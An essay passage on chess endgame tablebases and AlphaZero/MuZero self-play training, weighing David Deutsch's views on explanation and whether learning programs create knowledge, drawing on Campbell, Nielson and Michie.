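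The job is hard only because of its size. King and queen against king allows at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, if the computer treats rotations and mirror images as the same, and each further piece multiplies the number by roughly sixty. The complete seven-piece tables, which date from 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions. With eight pieces there are about 38 quadrillion. The free chess site Lichess has put some eight-piece tables online, but according to its *Op1*, full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

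### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight defend against a king and two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner, with its own king beside it. Kling and Horwitz judged the position a draw but gave no analysis. Chess writers accepted the verdict for more than a century, and a player with the knight could aim for this position, hoping to draw.

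Practical play did not settle the matter. Mikhail Tal won with the two bishops against Mikhail Botvinnik in their 1961 world championship match, but one win can't show whether the defence was unsound or Botvinnik played it badly. In *Brace of bishops*, a 1991 chess column in The Spectator, the columnist describes winning the same ending in 1975 with "no idea what the correct strategy was". The columnist simply crowded the enemy king and knight into a corner and won the knight in 25 moves, half the number the rules allowed. People, too, can sometimes play an ending well without being able to explain it. As late as 1981, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman thought the Kling and Horwitz position was "probably a draw".

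Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories then computed the ending with his chess machine Belle. *A Prophecy Fulfilled*, a 1983 article in the chess endings magazine *EG*, presented the result as evidence that a computer can change endgame theory. The two bishops win from nearly every starting position, but they may need up to 66 moves. From the Kling and Horwitz position they need 57.

The table was useful here much as Deutsch says an oracle would be. Kling and Horwitz had a theory about the position, and the table refuted it, as an experiment would. The table also refuted a more general theory. Reuben Fine, one of the strongest players of his day, wrote in a 1941 manual that without pawns a player must be at least a rook ahead to force checkmate, with two listed exceptions. Two bishops against a knight is a smaller advantage than a rook and was not one of his exceptions.

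Walter Browne, the United States champion, tried the easier ending of queen against rook in 1978, with Belle defending from a tablebase. Perfect play would have won within 31 moves, but after 45 Browne saw that he would not win within the fifty that the rules allowed. He studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position, capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. He must have learned something more general than a list of moves, because such a list would have been useless from the new starting position.

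John Roycroft, an English authority on endgames, and Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, studied whether people could learn the two-bishops ending in this way. Players can now describe the win in stages. The long wins all pass through the Kling and Horwitz set-up. The bishops and their king first drive the defenders out of it, which takes several moves, and then have to stop them from setting it up again in another corner. This explanation is real but coarse. It accounts for the two main phases and for Kling and Horwitz's mistake of taking a temporary shelter for a permanent one, but a player can't use it to work out which of twenty or so legal moves keeps the win on move 31.

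### The longest forced wins

As tablebases grew to cover more pieces, the longest known wins got longer. The longest win takes 115 moves with five pieces and 262 with six. The seven-piece record is 549 moves to checkmate.

ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that many people expected the longest eight-piece win to exceed a thousand moves. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed endgames for more than twenty years, found a win of 584 moves, which is still the longest known in 2026. White begins by moving a rook from a8 to f8 and, if both sides play perfectly, captures the black queen on move 584.

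Bourzutschky counts moves to *conversion*, meaning checkmate, or a capture or promotion that leads to a simpler win. Counting to checkmate instead can inflate a record. In the 549-move win, for example, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult ending begins only then.

Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer, played through the 262-move win, in which a rook and knight beat two knights. He called the experience "eerie", and thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Players have had similar trouble understanding the much more common ending of queen and pawn against queen. Tablebases show that the side with the pawn wins in many more positions than anyone had thought, but nobody has worked out the logic of the moves.

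### Where the analogy breaks

Deutsch's oracle can't design a spaceship, but a tablebase can in effect design a win. A player usually has at most a few dozen legal moves, and can look up the result of each and choose one that wins without understanding the position. With a policy, the player doesn't even have to look up the results, although a policy, unlike a tablebase, sometimes ranks a bad move above a good one.

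Prediction easily leads to design in these endgames because the options are few and the rules specify them all. A spaceship with only 300 yes-or-no design choices would have 2³⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could ask the oracle about each one, and a real design problem doesn't come with a list of choices.

A more promising way to do without explanations is to start with a poor design, make small random changes, and keep those that the oracle predicts will help. Deutsch can hardly say that this never works, since mutation and selection produced the wolf in much the same way. He could say that it is slow, and that somebody would still have to decide what counts as a better spaceship. But the claim that the oracle "could not design the spaceship for us" would then apply only to the oracle on its own, not to everything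 people could build around it without understanding spaceships.

The step about the explosion also partly fails inside chess. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov was defending a difficult ending against Anatoly Karpov. On move 66, only moving his bishop to the corner square h1 would have drawn. Kasparov played something else and lost, and analysts took about thirty years to establish that no other move would have saved him. A player can now check this at once in the tables that Lichess put online, and can use them to find the move that threw away the draw in any lost ending they cover. Deutsch's engineers would learn nothing so specific from being told that their ship explodes. But Kasparov would still have to work out what was wrong with the thinking behind his move.

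A tablebase's information is complete and perfect, which is the condition Deutsch set for weather forecasts, so an explanation would add nothing for a player who only wants to win the ending on the board. A policy can be wrong even when it gives a move a high probability, so someone deciding whether to rely on it has the same use for reasons as someone reading an ordinary weather forecast.

### What people still have to supply

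Even with a perfect table, people have to choose what to ask. Deutsch wonders how an oracle would help anyone build another like it, and the eight-piece tables suggest an answer. Computing them required the seven-piece tables, because every capture in an eight-piece position leads to a position with seven. But the seven-piece tables didn't show which of the 38 quadrillion new positions were worth computing.

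Bourzutschky and the programmer Niklas Fiekas selected positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can get past the other without a capture, so any move that isn't a capture leads to another position of the same kind. The computer can therefore get every result right while ignoring all other eight-piece positions. The restriction also shrinks the task, because two pawns can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways but can face each other in only 8 × 15 = 120.

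The resulting tables contain about 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach. According to Lichess, this is because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns, so at least one pair is likely to survive. The whole project depends on a human explanation of how pawns work.

People also decide what counts as the best move, so two correct tablebases can give different answers. In one position with king and queen against king and rook, a tablebase that minimises moves to conversion gives capturing the rook as the best move, with checkmate following on the third move. A tablebase that minimises moves to checkmate instead gives a check that leads to mate on the second move.

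People also make the rules. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. When computers found that some wins take longer, the international chess federation, FIDE, raised the limit for certain endings. For rook and bishop against rook, it allowed 100 moves, then 75, then fifty again. A tablebase can show exactly which wins each limit would rule out, but people have to decide how long a tired defender should have to keep defending.

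If FIDE went further and made stalemate a win instead of a draw, many entries in the existing tables would become wrong, and nothing in the tables would show which ones. (Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.) A player who understands why a king and pawn often fail to beat a lone king would know where to look first. In the standard defence, the attacker's last attempt to make progress leaves the defender in stalemate, so many of those draws would become wins. Unlike the table, the explanation has some reach beyond the rules under which players worked it out.

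Finding a general point in a tablebase's results is harder than it sounds. The grandmaster John Nunn, who used tablebase data to write a book on endings without pawns, warned that the percentage of won positions can be very misleading. With queen against two knights, the queen wins in about 73 per cent of all positions, yet Nunn calls the ending "undoubtedly a draw". In most of the positions counted, the knights are badly placed or far from their king, and their side loses quickly, but knights on reasonable squares near their king can usually hold the draw. To see this, Nunn had to examine the endings himself and judge which positions were typical.

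Players have drawn other general lessons from the tables. In queen against rook, the rook defends better by leaving its king earlier than players used to think, since they believed it should stay close for as long as possible. Analysts also used the tables to find a new way to defend with a rook against a rook and bishop, which a player can learn in an afternoon and use in positions they have never seen before.

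### Play that may have no short explanation

Some correct play may follow no general principle. A 584-move win might consist of hundreds of moves that work for unrelated reasons, each depending on exactly where every piece stands. The only full explanation of why a move wins would then be the calculation itself, including every defence and the reply to it.

The same worry came up in an online discussion of AI safety, where one participant challenged the others to know everything that the best Go program, KataGo, knows about Go. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict, without running KataGo, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as copying its moves, and to write a new program that plays like it without copying its numbers.

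Several people thought this was probably impossible. One suggested that much of the program's skill might amount to a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. The weights would be whatever numbers best predicted winning, and there would be no reason for them to follow from anything simpler. Another said endgame tablebases were an even clearer case, and asked what it would mean to understand one fully, beyond understanding the algorithm that builds it.

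A tablebase is extremely compressible in one sense, because a fairly small computer program containing the rules of chess and the method of working backwards can generate every entry. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula, which rewards accuracy and penalises length, such a program would be an excellent explanation of the table. Yet someone who has read the program still can't say why the knight loses in one position and holds in the next. The program is short but takes an enormous number of steps to run, and people want an explanation of an endgame to help them reach the answer in fewer steps.

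Such a shortcut may not always exist. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, the time needed to determine the winner grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst cases. So no set of principles can let people quickly judge every position on every board. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size, and it leaves room for principles that work in most positions. But it does show that a game can have simple rules and no simple account of perfect play.

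Deutsch can reply to this, because he never claimed that every fact has its own explanation. In *The Theory of Everything* he says he would not have minded being unable to memorise 600,000 species of beetle. He could likewise treat a 584-move win as a fact without its own explanation. We understand why the tablebase is correct and can check any line in it, so perhaps there is nothing more to understand about that win.

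This reply protects Deutsch's theory of knowledge but somewhat weakens the claim that explanation matters most in practice. In a difficult ending, the unexplained facts determine who wins. If much of a program's superiority over people consists of such facts, research will never turn that superiority into principles a person could use.

How much of a program's knowledge people can learn is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between games. In the discussion about KataGo, one Go player guessed that chess programs beat people mostly through tactics that depend on the details of a single position, while Go programs owe more of their advantage to better judgement of shapes and the whole board, which people might be able to learn. Another participant proposed a more modest test than learning everything, which was whether someone could compress the program's knowledge into a one-year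 course for professionals. The course could leave out the exact numbers and keep whatever people can express in their own concepts. That seems a much better target, and it might be achievable even if people failed to learn everything.

### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

People who doubted the Go challenge often saw the human mind as the obstacle. One wrote that we may be unable to think about Go in the ways the program does. Deutsch rejects this because he thinks human understanding is universal.

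In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch began with hardware, arguing that the brain is a universal computer. It can run any program that any other computer can run, so its only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

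The astronomer Martin Rees holds the opposite view. Apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and Rees thinks some concepts may be beyond humans in the same way, however much memory we added. Deutsch answers that any special hardware for grasping such concepts could only be another computer. It would exchange signals with the rest of the brain, as every part of the brain already does. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so a person who lacked the hardware could be fitted with one.

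Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. He also asked how the theory fits the many adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, let alone explain quantum computing. Deutsch attributed this to ideas and culture, except in cases of brain damage, and compared it to never having learned Mandarin. That answer is hard to test, because he also says that a person may lack the ideas needed even to want to learn. But the argument about hardware doesn't depend on that answer, only on the premise that thinking is computation, which many scientists accept and some philosophers dispute.

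Even if Deutsch is right, universality doesn't answer the objection that some play has no short explanation. He grants in the same interview that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He claims that people can grasp any explanation that any other being can grasp, but this doesn't imply that every winning move has an explanation. With enough extra memory, a player could memorise the whole seven-piece tablebase and never misplay an ending that it covers. Deutsch's comparison with the astronomical archives implies that memorising all these facts would not, in itself, improve the player's understanding of the endings.

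## How a program acquires its strategy, and who creates the knowledge in it

Anyone who knows how to build a tablebase also knows why every entry in it is right. The method is hopeless with all 32 pieces on the board, so AlphaZero had to develop its chess strategy another way, by playing against itself for nine hours, beginning with more or less random moves. Deutsch has said that the knowledge in some other programs came from their programmers. To judge whether that is true of AlphaZero, we need to know what its programmers put in and what happened after that.

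### Choosing a move

AlphaZero's network is a function that takes a position and returns two things. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it in roughly this form:

(p, v) = f(s, θ)

Here *s* is the position and θ is all the weights in the network. The output *p* is the policy, a list with a probability for every move. The output *v* is the network's estimate of the average result, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. A *v* of 0.3 would be correct for a position that the player wins 30 per cent of the time and otherwise draws, or wins 65 per cent of the time and otherwise loses.

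During training, the program runs 800 *simulations* before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that new position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line.

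Silver and colleagues explain in words how a simulation picks its moves: it favours those with a high value, a high probability and few previous tries. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which uses AlphaZero's constants for board games. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

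score = Q + k × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

- *Q* is the average value of the simulations that have gone through this move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- *P* is the probability that the policy gives the move.
- *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves in the position.
- *k* starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

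Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look promising but have rarely been tried. Suppose a player has three legal moves and the search has run 16 simulations. The square root of 16 is 4, so the bonus is 5 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castling | 0.60 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exchanging queens | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
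| Sacrificing a knight | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The policy gives the sacrifice a low probability, but the next simulation tries it. If that simulation returns a value of 0.75, the sacrifice's average rises to 0.65 and its score to about 0.82, so the search tries it again. If it returns only 0.15, the average drops to 0.35 and the score to about 0.52, and the search goes back to castling.

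When the simulations are finished, the program counts how often it tried each move. Suppose it tried castling 200 times, the exchange 40 times and the sacrifice 560 times. The shares of the total are then 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70, and this list is called π. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the largest share. In training, it picks a move at random in these proportions so that its games vary.

### Learning from the games

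At the start of training the weights are random, so *p* and *v* mean nothing, and the only reliable information comes from the rules of chess. When a game or a simulation ends in checkmate, the program scores it correctly whatever the network outputs. The network can then learn to recognise positions just before checkmate, and later the positions that tend to lead to those. This is a little like building a tablebase backwards from the end, except that the network produces only estimates and must apply them to positions that never came up in training.

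For each position in a finished game, the program keeps the search shares π and the final result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1 for the player whose turn it was. Training changes the weights so as to reduce this quantity, called the *loss*:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is the squared difference between the actual result, *z*, and the result the network predicted, *v*. If the player in the example won and the network had output a *v* of 0.1, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

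In πᵀ log p, each share in π is multiplied by the logarithm of the matching probability in *p*, and the products are added up. The ᵀ is notation for multiplying two lists this way. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes the whole term positive. In the example, the policy gave the moves 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the search arrived at 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70, so the term is about 1.80. If training shifts the policy to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the term falls to about 1.10. Its minimum is about 0.75, when *p* equals π.

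In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and *c* is a constant that sets how much that sum counts. The term keeps the weights from growing large, a common precaution against fitting accidental features of particular games.

In *gradient descent*, the training program works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, and then adjusts all the weights by a small amount. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 such steps, each using 4,096 positions, and AlphaZero played its next games with the updated weights.

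This is somewhat circular, since the policy learns to imitate a search that relies on the policy. It works because looking ahead usually improves on the policy's initial suggestions. Once the policy has learned the improvement, the next search starts from better suggestions and can improve on them again. The game results correct *v*, and although a single result may be misleading, because players sometimes win from lost positions, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself.

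Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on Atari video games. After training, it played well even when allowed only one simulation, so that it chose its actions from the policy alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built into AlphaZero. Together with the general machinery, people supplied:

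- the rules, which the program used to generate positions, rule out illegal moves and score finished games;
- the goal, in the form of the numbers −1, 0 and +1;
- a network whose inputs and outputs have the grid shape of a board, with extra inputs for matters such as castling rights and repeated positions;
- the search formula, the training procedure and their settings;
- the typical number of legal moves in each game, which set the amount of random noise in the choice of moves, and the typical length of a game, which determined when to stop an endless one and call it a draw.

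People had given the 2016 version of Stockfish several things that AlphaZero did not have: values for the pieces, a book of openings, endgame tablebases, and rules about pawn structure, king safety and the advantage of having both bishops.

The training loop produced AlphaZero's weights, which account for everything in its play beyond the rules and the search. Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve most popular human openings, each of which appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero had found all twelve and played them frequently during training, though nobody had shown it a human game. People and the program had apparently found some of the same facts about chess.

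Search alone can't account for the strength of AlphaZero's play. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of the hundred games. It had to get more out of each position, and it used its weights to do so.

### The walking robot

Deutsch makes his fullest argument for giving programmers the credit in *The Beginning of Infinity*, published six years before AlphaZero. He imagines a graduate student who wants to build a robot that walks better than earlier ones. The student designs the legs, motors and sensors, then starts on the program that controls them. Veering by one angle is much like veering by another, so the student writes a single subroutine for all angles. After solving as many such sub-problems as possible, the student has something like a language for giving instructions about walking.

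The "evolution" begins only after this. A computer makes random variants of a simple program written in this language, tests each in a simulation, keeps the best one and makes variants of that. After thousands of rounds the robot may walk quite well.

Deutsch agrees that this is useful and involves variation and selection. But he doubts that it creates any knowledge, because the student's creativity is a more obvious explanation of the robot's skill. The language already encodes general truths about geometry and mechanics, and the student designed it with walking in mind. Improvement also tends to stop once the robot has achieved the student's aim, as we would expect if the student had supplied all the knowledge. Deutsch concedes that this isn't conclusive, since biological evolution gets stuck too.

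Deutsch makes a similar point about muscles. When exercise strengthens someone's muscles, it creates no new knowledge, because the genes already contain what is needed to reach any strength that exercise can produce. But when a species evolves stronger muscles, its genes gain knowledge. Both look like improvement from the outside, so we need an explanation of where the improvement came from to tell them apart.

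*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that evolving programs have often surprised the people who ran them, sometimes by defeating their intentions. It therefore seems odd to say that researchers supplied a trick they hadn't thought of and didn't want. But surprise is weak evidence, because people are often surprised by what follows from their own ideas, and Deutsch says that even the programmer is in no position to judge who created such a small amount of knowledge.

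To settle the matter, Deutsch proposes an experiment that does not involve the graduate student. The experimenters would take a robot that already walks as part of some ordinary job and replace its program with random numbers. The only mutations would be the kinds of error its processor makes anyway. If the robot ever walked better than it did originally, Deutsch writes, he would be mistaken, and if it went on improving after that, he would be "very much mistaken".

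AlphaZero meets part of this test. Its weights began as random numbers, and it ended up playing better than any program people had written by hand. But its designers gave it a search suited to two-player games and a method of adjusting the weights that is far more efficient than random error. Deutsch also wants the language the robot's program is written in to evolve along with the program, but the layout of AlphaZero's network never changed.

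How much this matters depends on how much knowledge of chess the design contained, which was probably very little. DeepMind had developed the network for Go. Silver and colleagues explain that it suits Go's rules, which are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points, but suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the whole board and pawns only move forwards. The student's language, by contrast, was made for walking. The details of the design also made little difference, since the program learned only slightly more slowly and ended up almost as good when the researchers replaced the grid of possible moves with a plain list.

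### A fixed goal and a narrow search

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design, in 1948, has come from "ingeniously confining the program's attention" to continuations likely to lead to a win. He adds in brackets, "or making it confine its attention".

The words in brackets seem to cover AlphaZero, whose policy steers the search away from most moves, but they omit a large difference in what the programmer has to know. Writing a rule for ignoring certain captures requires knowing something about captures, whereas making a program learn which moves to ignore doesn't require knowing anything about those moves. The description also leaves out that AlphaZero's designers widened the search by giving little-tried moves a bonus and adding random noise to the policy's probabilities. Without these, the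 program might never have discovered that a move its policy rated as unlikely was good.

The essay is mainly about how a chess program differs from an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Deutsch would consider a person. An AGI could refuse to play, choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them. This is true of AlphaZero, which couldn't change the numbers that stand for winning and losing. That is a good reason not to call the program a person, but it has less bearing on who created the strategy. A wolf's genes didn't choose their goal either, yet Deutsch thinks that evolution created the knowledge in them.

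In the TNO interview, Deutsch said that the knowledge in some AI programs had been "programmed beforehand", "although perhaps not deliberately". A programmer does this, for example, by deciding which data are relevant. Deutsch allowed that an AI may arrive at new implications of the knowledge that people put in, but said that it can't create something new.

The rules of chess determine which moves win, so in a sense AlphaZero only found implications of those rules. But finding an implication can take a great deal of work, and someone who has only the rules does not yet know how to play well. Euclid's axioms, given suitable definitions, also determine that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and nobody thinks that whoever laid down the axioms deserves the credit for each theorem.

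Deutsch can't use the related argument that AlphaZero's program and its random starting numbers fixed the outcome in advance, so that nothing new could have appeared. He says in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that we lose no generality by assuming that an AGI is deterministic, and he thinks an AGI would create knowledge.

### All or nothing

The LessWrong post *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* goes further than Deutsch does in these passages. "Critical rationalism" is Popper's name for his philosophy, and the post defends a version that draws on Deutsch. It holds that an entity can create either every possible kind of knowledge or none. The post therefore argues that AlphaGo creates no knowledge, even about Go, because it can't learn to ride a bicycle or write a LessWrong post. On this view, the knowledge AlphaGo uses came from its programmers, and "they expended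 the creativity".

Evolution is a problem for this argument. The post compares AlphaGo to a dog, whose abilities come from knowledge that evolution created. But evolution has never produced an explanation, except through the people who evolved. If evolution can create one kind of knowledge and not another, a program might too. Deutsch does believe in a jump to universality, in which the ability to create explanations arrives all at once, but that leaves room for processes that create only non-explanatory knowledge.

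In the comments, a reader objected that AlphaZero was given no knowledge of the games except their rules. A defender of the post replied that choosing a limited domain and designing an algorithm that works in it is itself domain knowledge. Another comment put the point better: self-play works for chess but not for poetry, a fact the programmers knew and AlphaZero did not discover.

That is correct, and people did make that contribution. But knowing that self-play will work for chess is different from knowing how to play chess. A person could know that self-play will work and still lose every game. Similarly, a school head who appoints a good mathematics teacher may deserve credit for the pupils' progress without knowing how to solve their equations.

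### Taking the human contribution away

The post's author also complained that AlphaGo Zero couldn't learn the rules of even one game, whereas people can learn the rules of all kinds of games. Two years after AlphaZero, DeepMind removed most of this limitation.

MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but it doesn't use the rules to work out what happens after a move. One part of its network turns the position into numbers. Another part takes those numbers and a possible move, and produces new numbers that stand in for the next position. A third part calculates *p* and *v* from the numbers. Training corrects the network only when its predictions of moves, results and rewards are wrong, so the numbers don't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognise.

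During the search, MuZero isn't told which replies are legal or when the game is over, so a simulation can continue past checkmate. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the network quickly learns not to suggest illegal moves, because they never occur in the games it learns from. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

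People still contributed some knowledge of the rules. MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in the actual position, although not in the positions it imagines, and other software runs the game and reports who won. For chess, the designers also increased the number of past positions in the network's input to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly, presumably because of the fifty-move rule, which covers fifty moves by each side. Their choice is a good example of what Deutsch means by telling a program which data are relevant, but it only helps the program recognise a draw, not find a winning plan.

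DeepMind removed human knowledge from its programs in several steps, ending with MuZero. AlphaGo learned first from human games. AlphaGo Zero used none, but its programmers turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the game. AlphaZero didn't use these symmetries, and still won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This wasn't AlphaGo Zero's strongest version, which trained for far longer. MuZero then did without the rules of the game in its search.

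The programs didn't get worse as DeepMind took away more of the human knowledge, though we would expect them to if people had supplied most of the knowledge in them. This resembles the experiment Deutsch asked for, in which someone removes the human knowledge from a system and looks at what is left. It wasn't a controlled experiment, however, because the researchers also improved other things along the way.

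The programmers can't have put AlphaZero's Go strategy into the program, on purpose or by accident, because nobody knew it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game programs, notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge from games.

Deutsch could answer that DeepMind's researchers had something more valuable, the idea for a program that would find the strategy. They did, and it was explanatory knowledge with considerable reach, as its success in several games shows. But if the maker of a learning system also creates whatever the system learns, then evolution made Einstein's brain and therefore discovered general relativity. Deutsch would rightly reject that. The natural conclusion is that the training created the knowledge of how to play, while the researchers created the knowledge of how to make a program learn.

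### Campbell, Nielson and the two sources

That conclusion conflicts with a thesis people often associate with Deutsch, that only biological evolution and human minds have ever created knowledge. Bruce Nielson, who hosts the podcast The Theory of Anything with Peter Johansen, calls this the "two sources hypothesis" and has spent several episodes criticising it.

Nielson draws on the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that knowledge of every kind grows through *blind variation and selective retention*. One process produces variants with no advance information about which will succeed, and another preserves those that do. Campbell applied this idea well beyond genes and scientific theories. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, treat it as the most suitable kind of explanation wherever one thing has come to fit another. The thesis could turn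 out to be false, and *Without Miracles* suggests looking for cases in which knowledge arises in some other way, such as by passively absorbing regularities from experience.

AlphaZero is an interesting case for Campbell's thesis because gradient descent isn't blind, but calculates which way to change each weight. AlphaGo Zero also selected among rival networks, since each new version had to win 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier one before replacing it in self-play. AlphaZero dropped this contest and continually updated a single network.

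Variation and selection are easier to find in the moves. The program adds random noise to the policy and tries moves before their value is established. The search explores further those that turn out well, and training preserves the result in the weights. So AlphaZero seems to fit Campbell's description in part. It uses a directed method to store what a partly blind process has found. Someone could object that the trials aren't blind, because the policy favours some moves from the outset. Campbell's defenders can reply that the policy came to favour those moves through earlier trials, and that it favoured none when the weights were random.

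Campbell's claim that all knowledge comes from variation and selection doesn't settle the question about AlphaZero, because it doesn't imply that all variation and selection creates knowledge. Deutsch could accept the first claim, and he uses the walking robot to argue against the second.

Nielson criticizes Deutsch more directly in *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, an episode of the podcast. He asks whether evolving a walking program creates knowledge, and points out an apparent contradiction. The program seems to meet Deutsch's definition of knowledge, because it is adapted to its purpose and people keep it because it works. Yet Nielson takes Deutsch to deny that it is knowledge. The next episode, *The Constructor Theory of Knowledge*, considers whether Deutsch and Marletto's constructor theory of knowledge can remove the contradiction by excluding the walking program.

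In *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?*, Nielson considers other cases that seem to fit the definition, including machine learning, animal behaviour and the immune system. The immune system is a particularly good example. When a new virus infects someone, cells that make antibodies multiply and mutate, and those whose antibodies bind best to the virus survive. The body ends up with information about the virus that was not in the genes it inherited. Nielson later proposed the name "simul-knowledge" for adapted information from outside the two sources. According to *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge*, it is easy to produce a theory of it by taking the constructor theory of knowledge and adding no unstated conditions.

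Nielson is right about the definition, which doesn't mention where the information came from. But a closer reading of the chapter about the robot mostly resolves the contradiction. Deutsch suggests there that all the knowledge in the successful robot may have come from the programmer, which only makes sense if the robot contains knowledge. He doubts that running the evolutionary program *created* it.

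It is less clear whether Deutsch holds the two-sources thesis at all. Nielson and Johansen (2025), in *Campbell vs Deutsch*, attribute it to him but add in brackets, "Does he argue that?" Some of his remarks suggest he does. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he describes creative conjecture and criticism as the processes by which "all new knowledge is created". Taken literally, this would exclude even the knowledge in genes, so he must mean the knowledge that people create.

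The chapter about the robot is more careful. Deutsch says that artificial evolution *will* create knowledge one day but doubts that it has done so yet, and he describes a result that would prove him wrong. So he can't think that only organisms and people could ever create knowledge. At most, he thinks nothing else had created any by 2011, and self-taught game programs may have done so since without contradicting anything else in his philosophy.

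### "Possible in chess, but not in the economy"

Patel put almost exactly this case to Deutsch. He first asked whether a program trained on financial history to make a trillion dollars on the stock market would be a very powerful AI, even if it wasn't an AGI. Deutsch replied that the credit belongs to the programmer. He argued that if someone builds a "dumb arbitrage machine" (one that profits from differences in price between markets) and makes a fortune from trades too complicated for anyone else to notice, the valuable thing is the person's idea of how to search for such trades. He compared this to inventing the paperclip, which could also make someone a fortune without anyone giving the credit to the paperclip.

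Patel objected that modern programs aren't like the chess engines of the 1990s, since AlphaZero started as "almost a blank neural net". He suggested that if someone gave financial history to a network like that, it would be fair to say the AI had figured out the right trades.

Deutsch answered, "I think it's possible in chess, but not in the economy." He explained that arbitrage can make some money, but most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone when almost everyone thought it wouldn't work. In his view, the only kind of AI that could have that idea is an AGI.

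Patel had asked whether the AI itself could figure something out, so the natural reading of the answer is that in chess it can. That concedes most of what is at issue here, because it means a program that isn't a person can arrive at a strategy its programmers didn't put in, and so create non-explanatory knowledge. It would also mean the LessWrong post is wrong about Go, unless Go differs from chess in some way nobody has mentioned.

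We shouldn't put too much weight on a few words in a conversation. Deutsch may have meant only that the method works in chess, without taking back what he had just said about who deserves the credit. But he said the economy is different because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and that reason has nothing to do with programmers. If the programmers' creativity explained AlphaZero's success, he could have said so again, and that answer would have covered both cases.

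His distinction between chess and the economy is reasonable, though less sharp than he made it sound. Choosing among shares on an exchange is somewhat like choosing among legal moves, and Deutsch admits that a machine might make money that way. But AlphaZero could play 44 million games and learn the true result of each, because the rules of chess determine exactly what every move does. There is only one financial history, and no one can replay it to see what would have happened after a different trade. Inventing a product is even less like chess, because before someone thought of the smartphone, it wasn't on any list of options that a program could have searched.

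## What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

Nobody explained AlphaZero's strategy while training was creating it, but this doesn't show that nobody could. Some long endgame wins may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself, and much of AlphaZero's play might be like that, or it might be unexplained only because few people have tried. Researchers have now tried to find explanations by looking inside the networks and by testing whether people can learn from what is there.

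### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In 1988, Donald Michie, who had studied whether people could learn the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, proposed three grades of machine learning.

- **Weak:** the program uses data to improve its own performance on new cases.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone.

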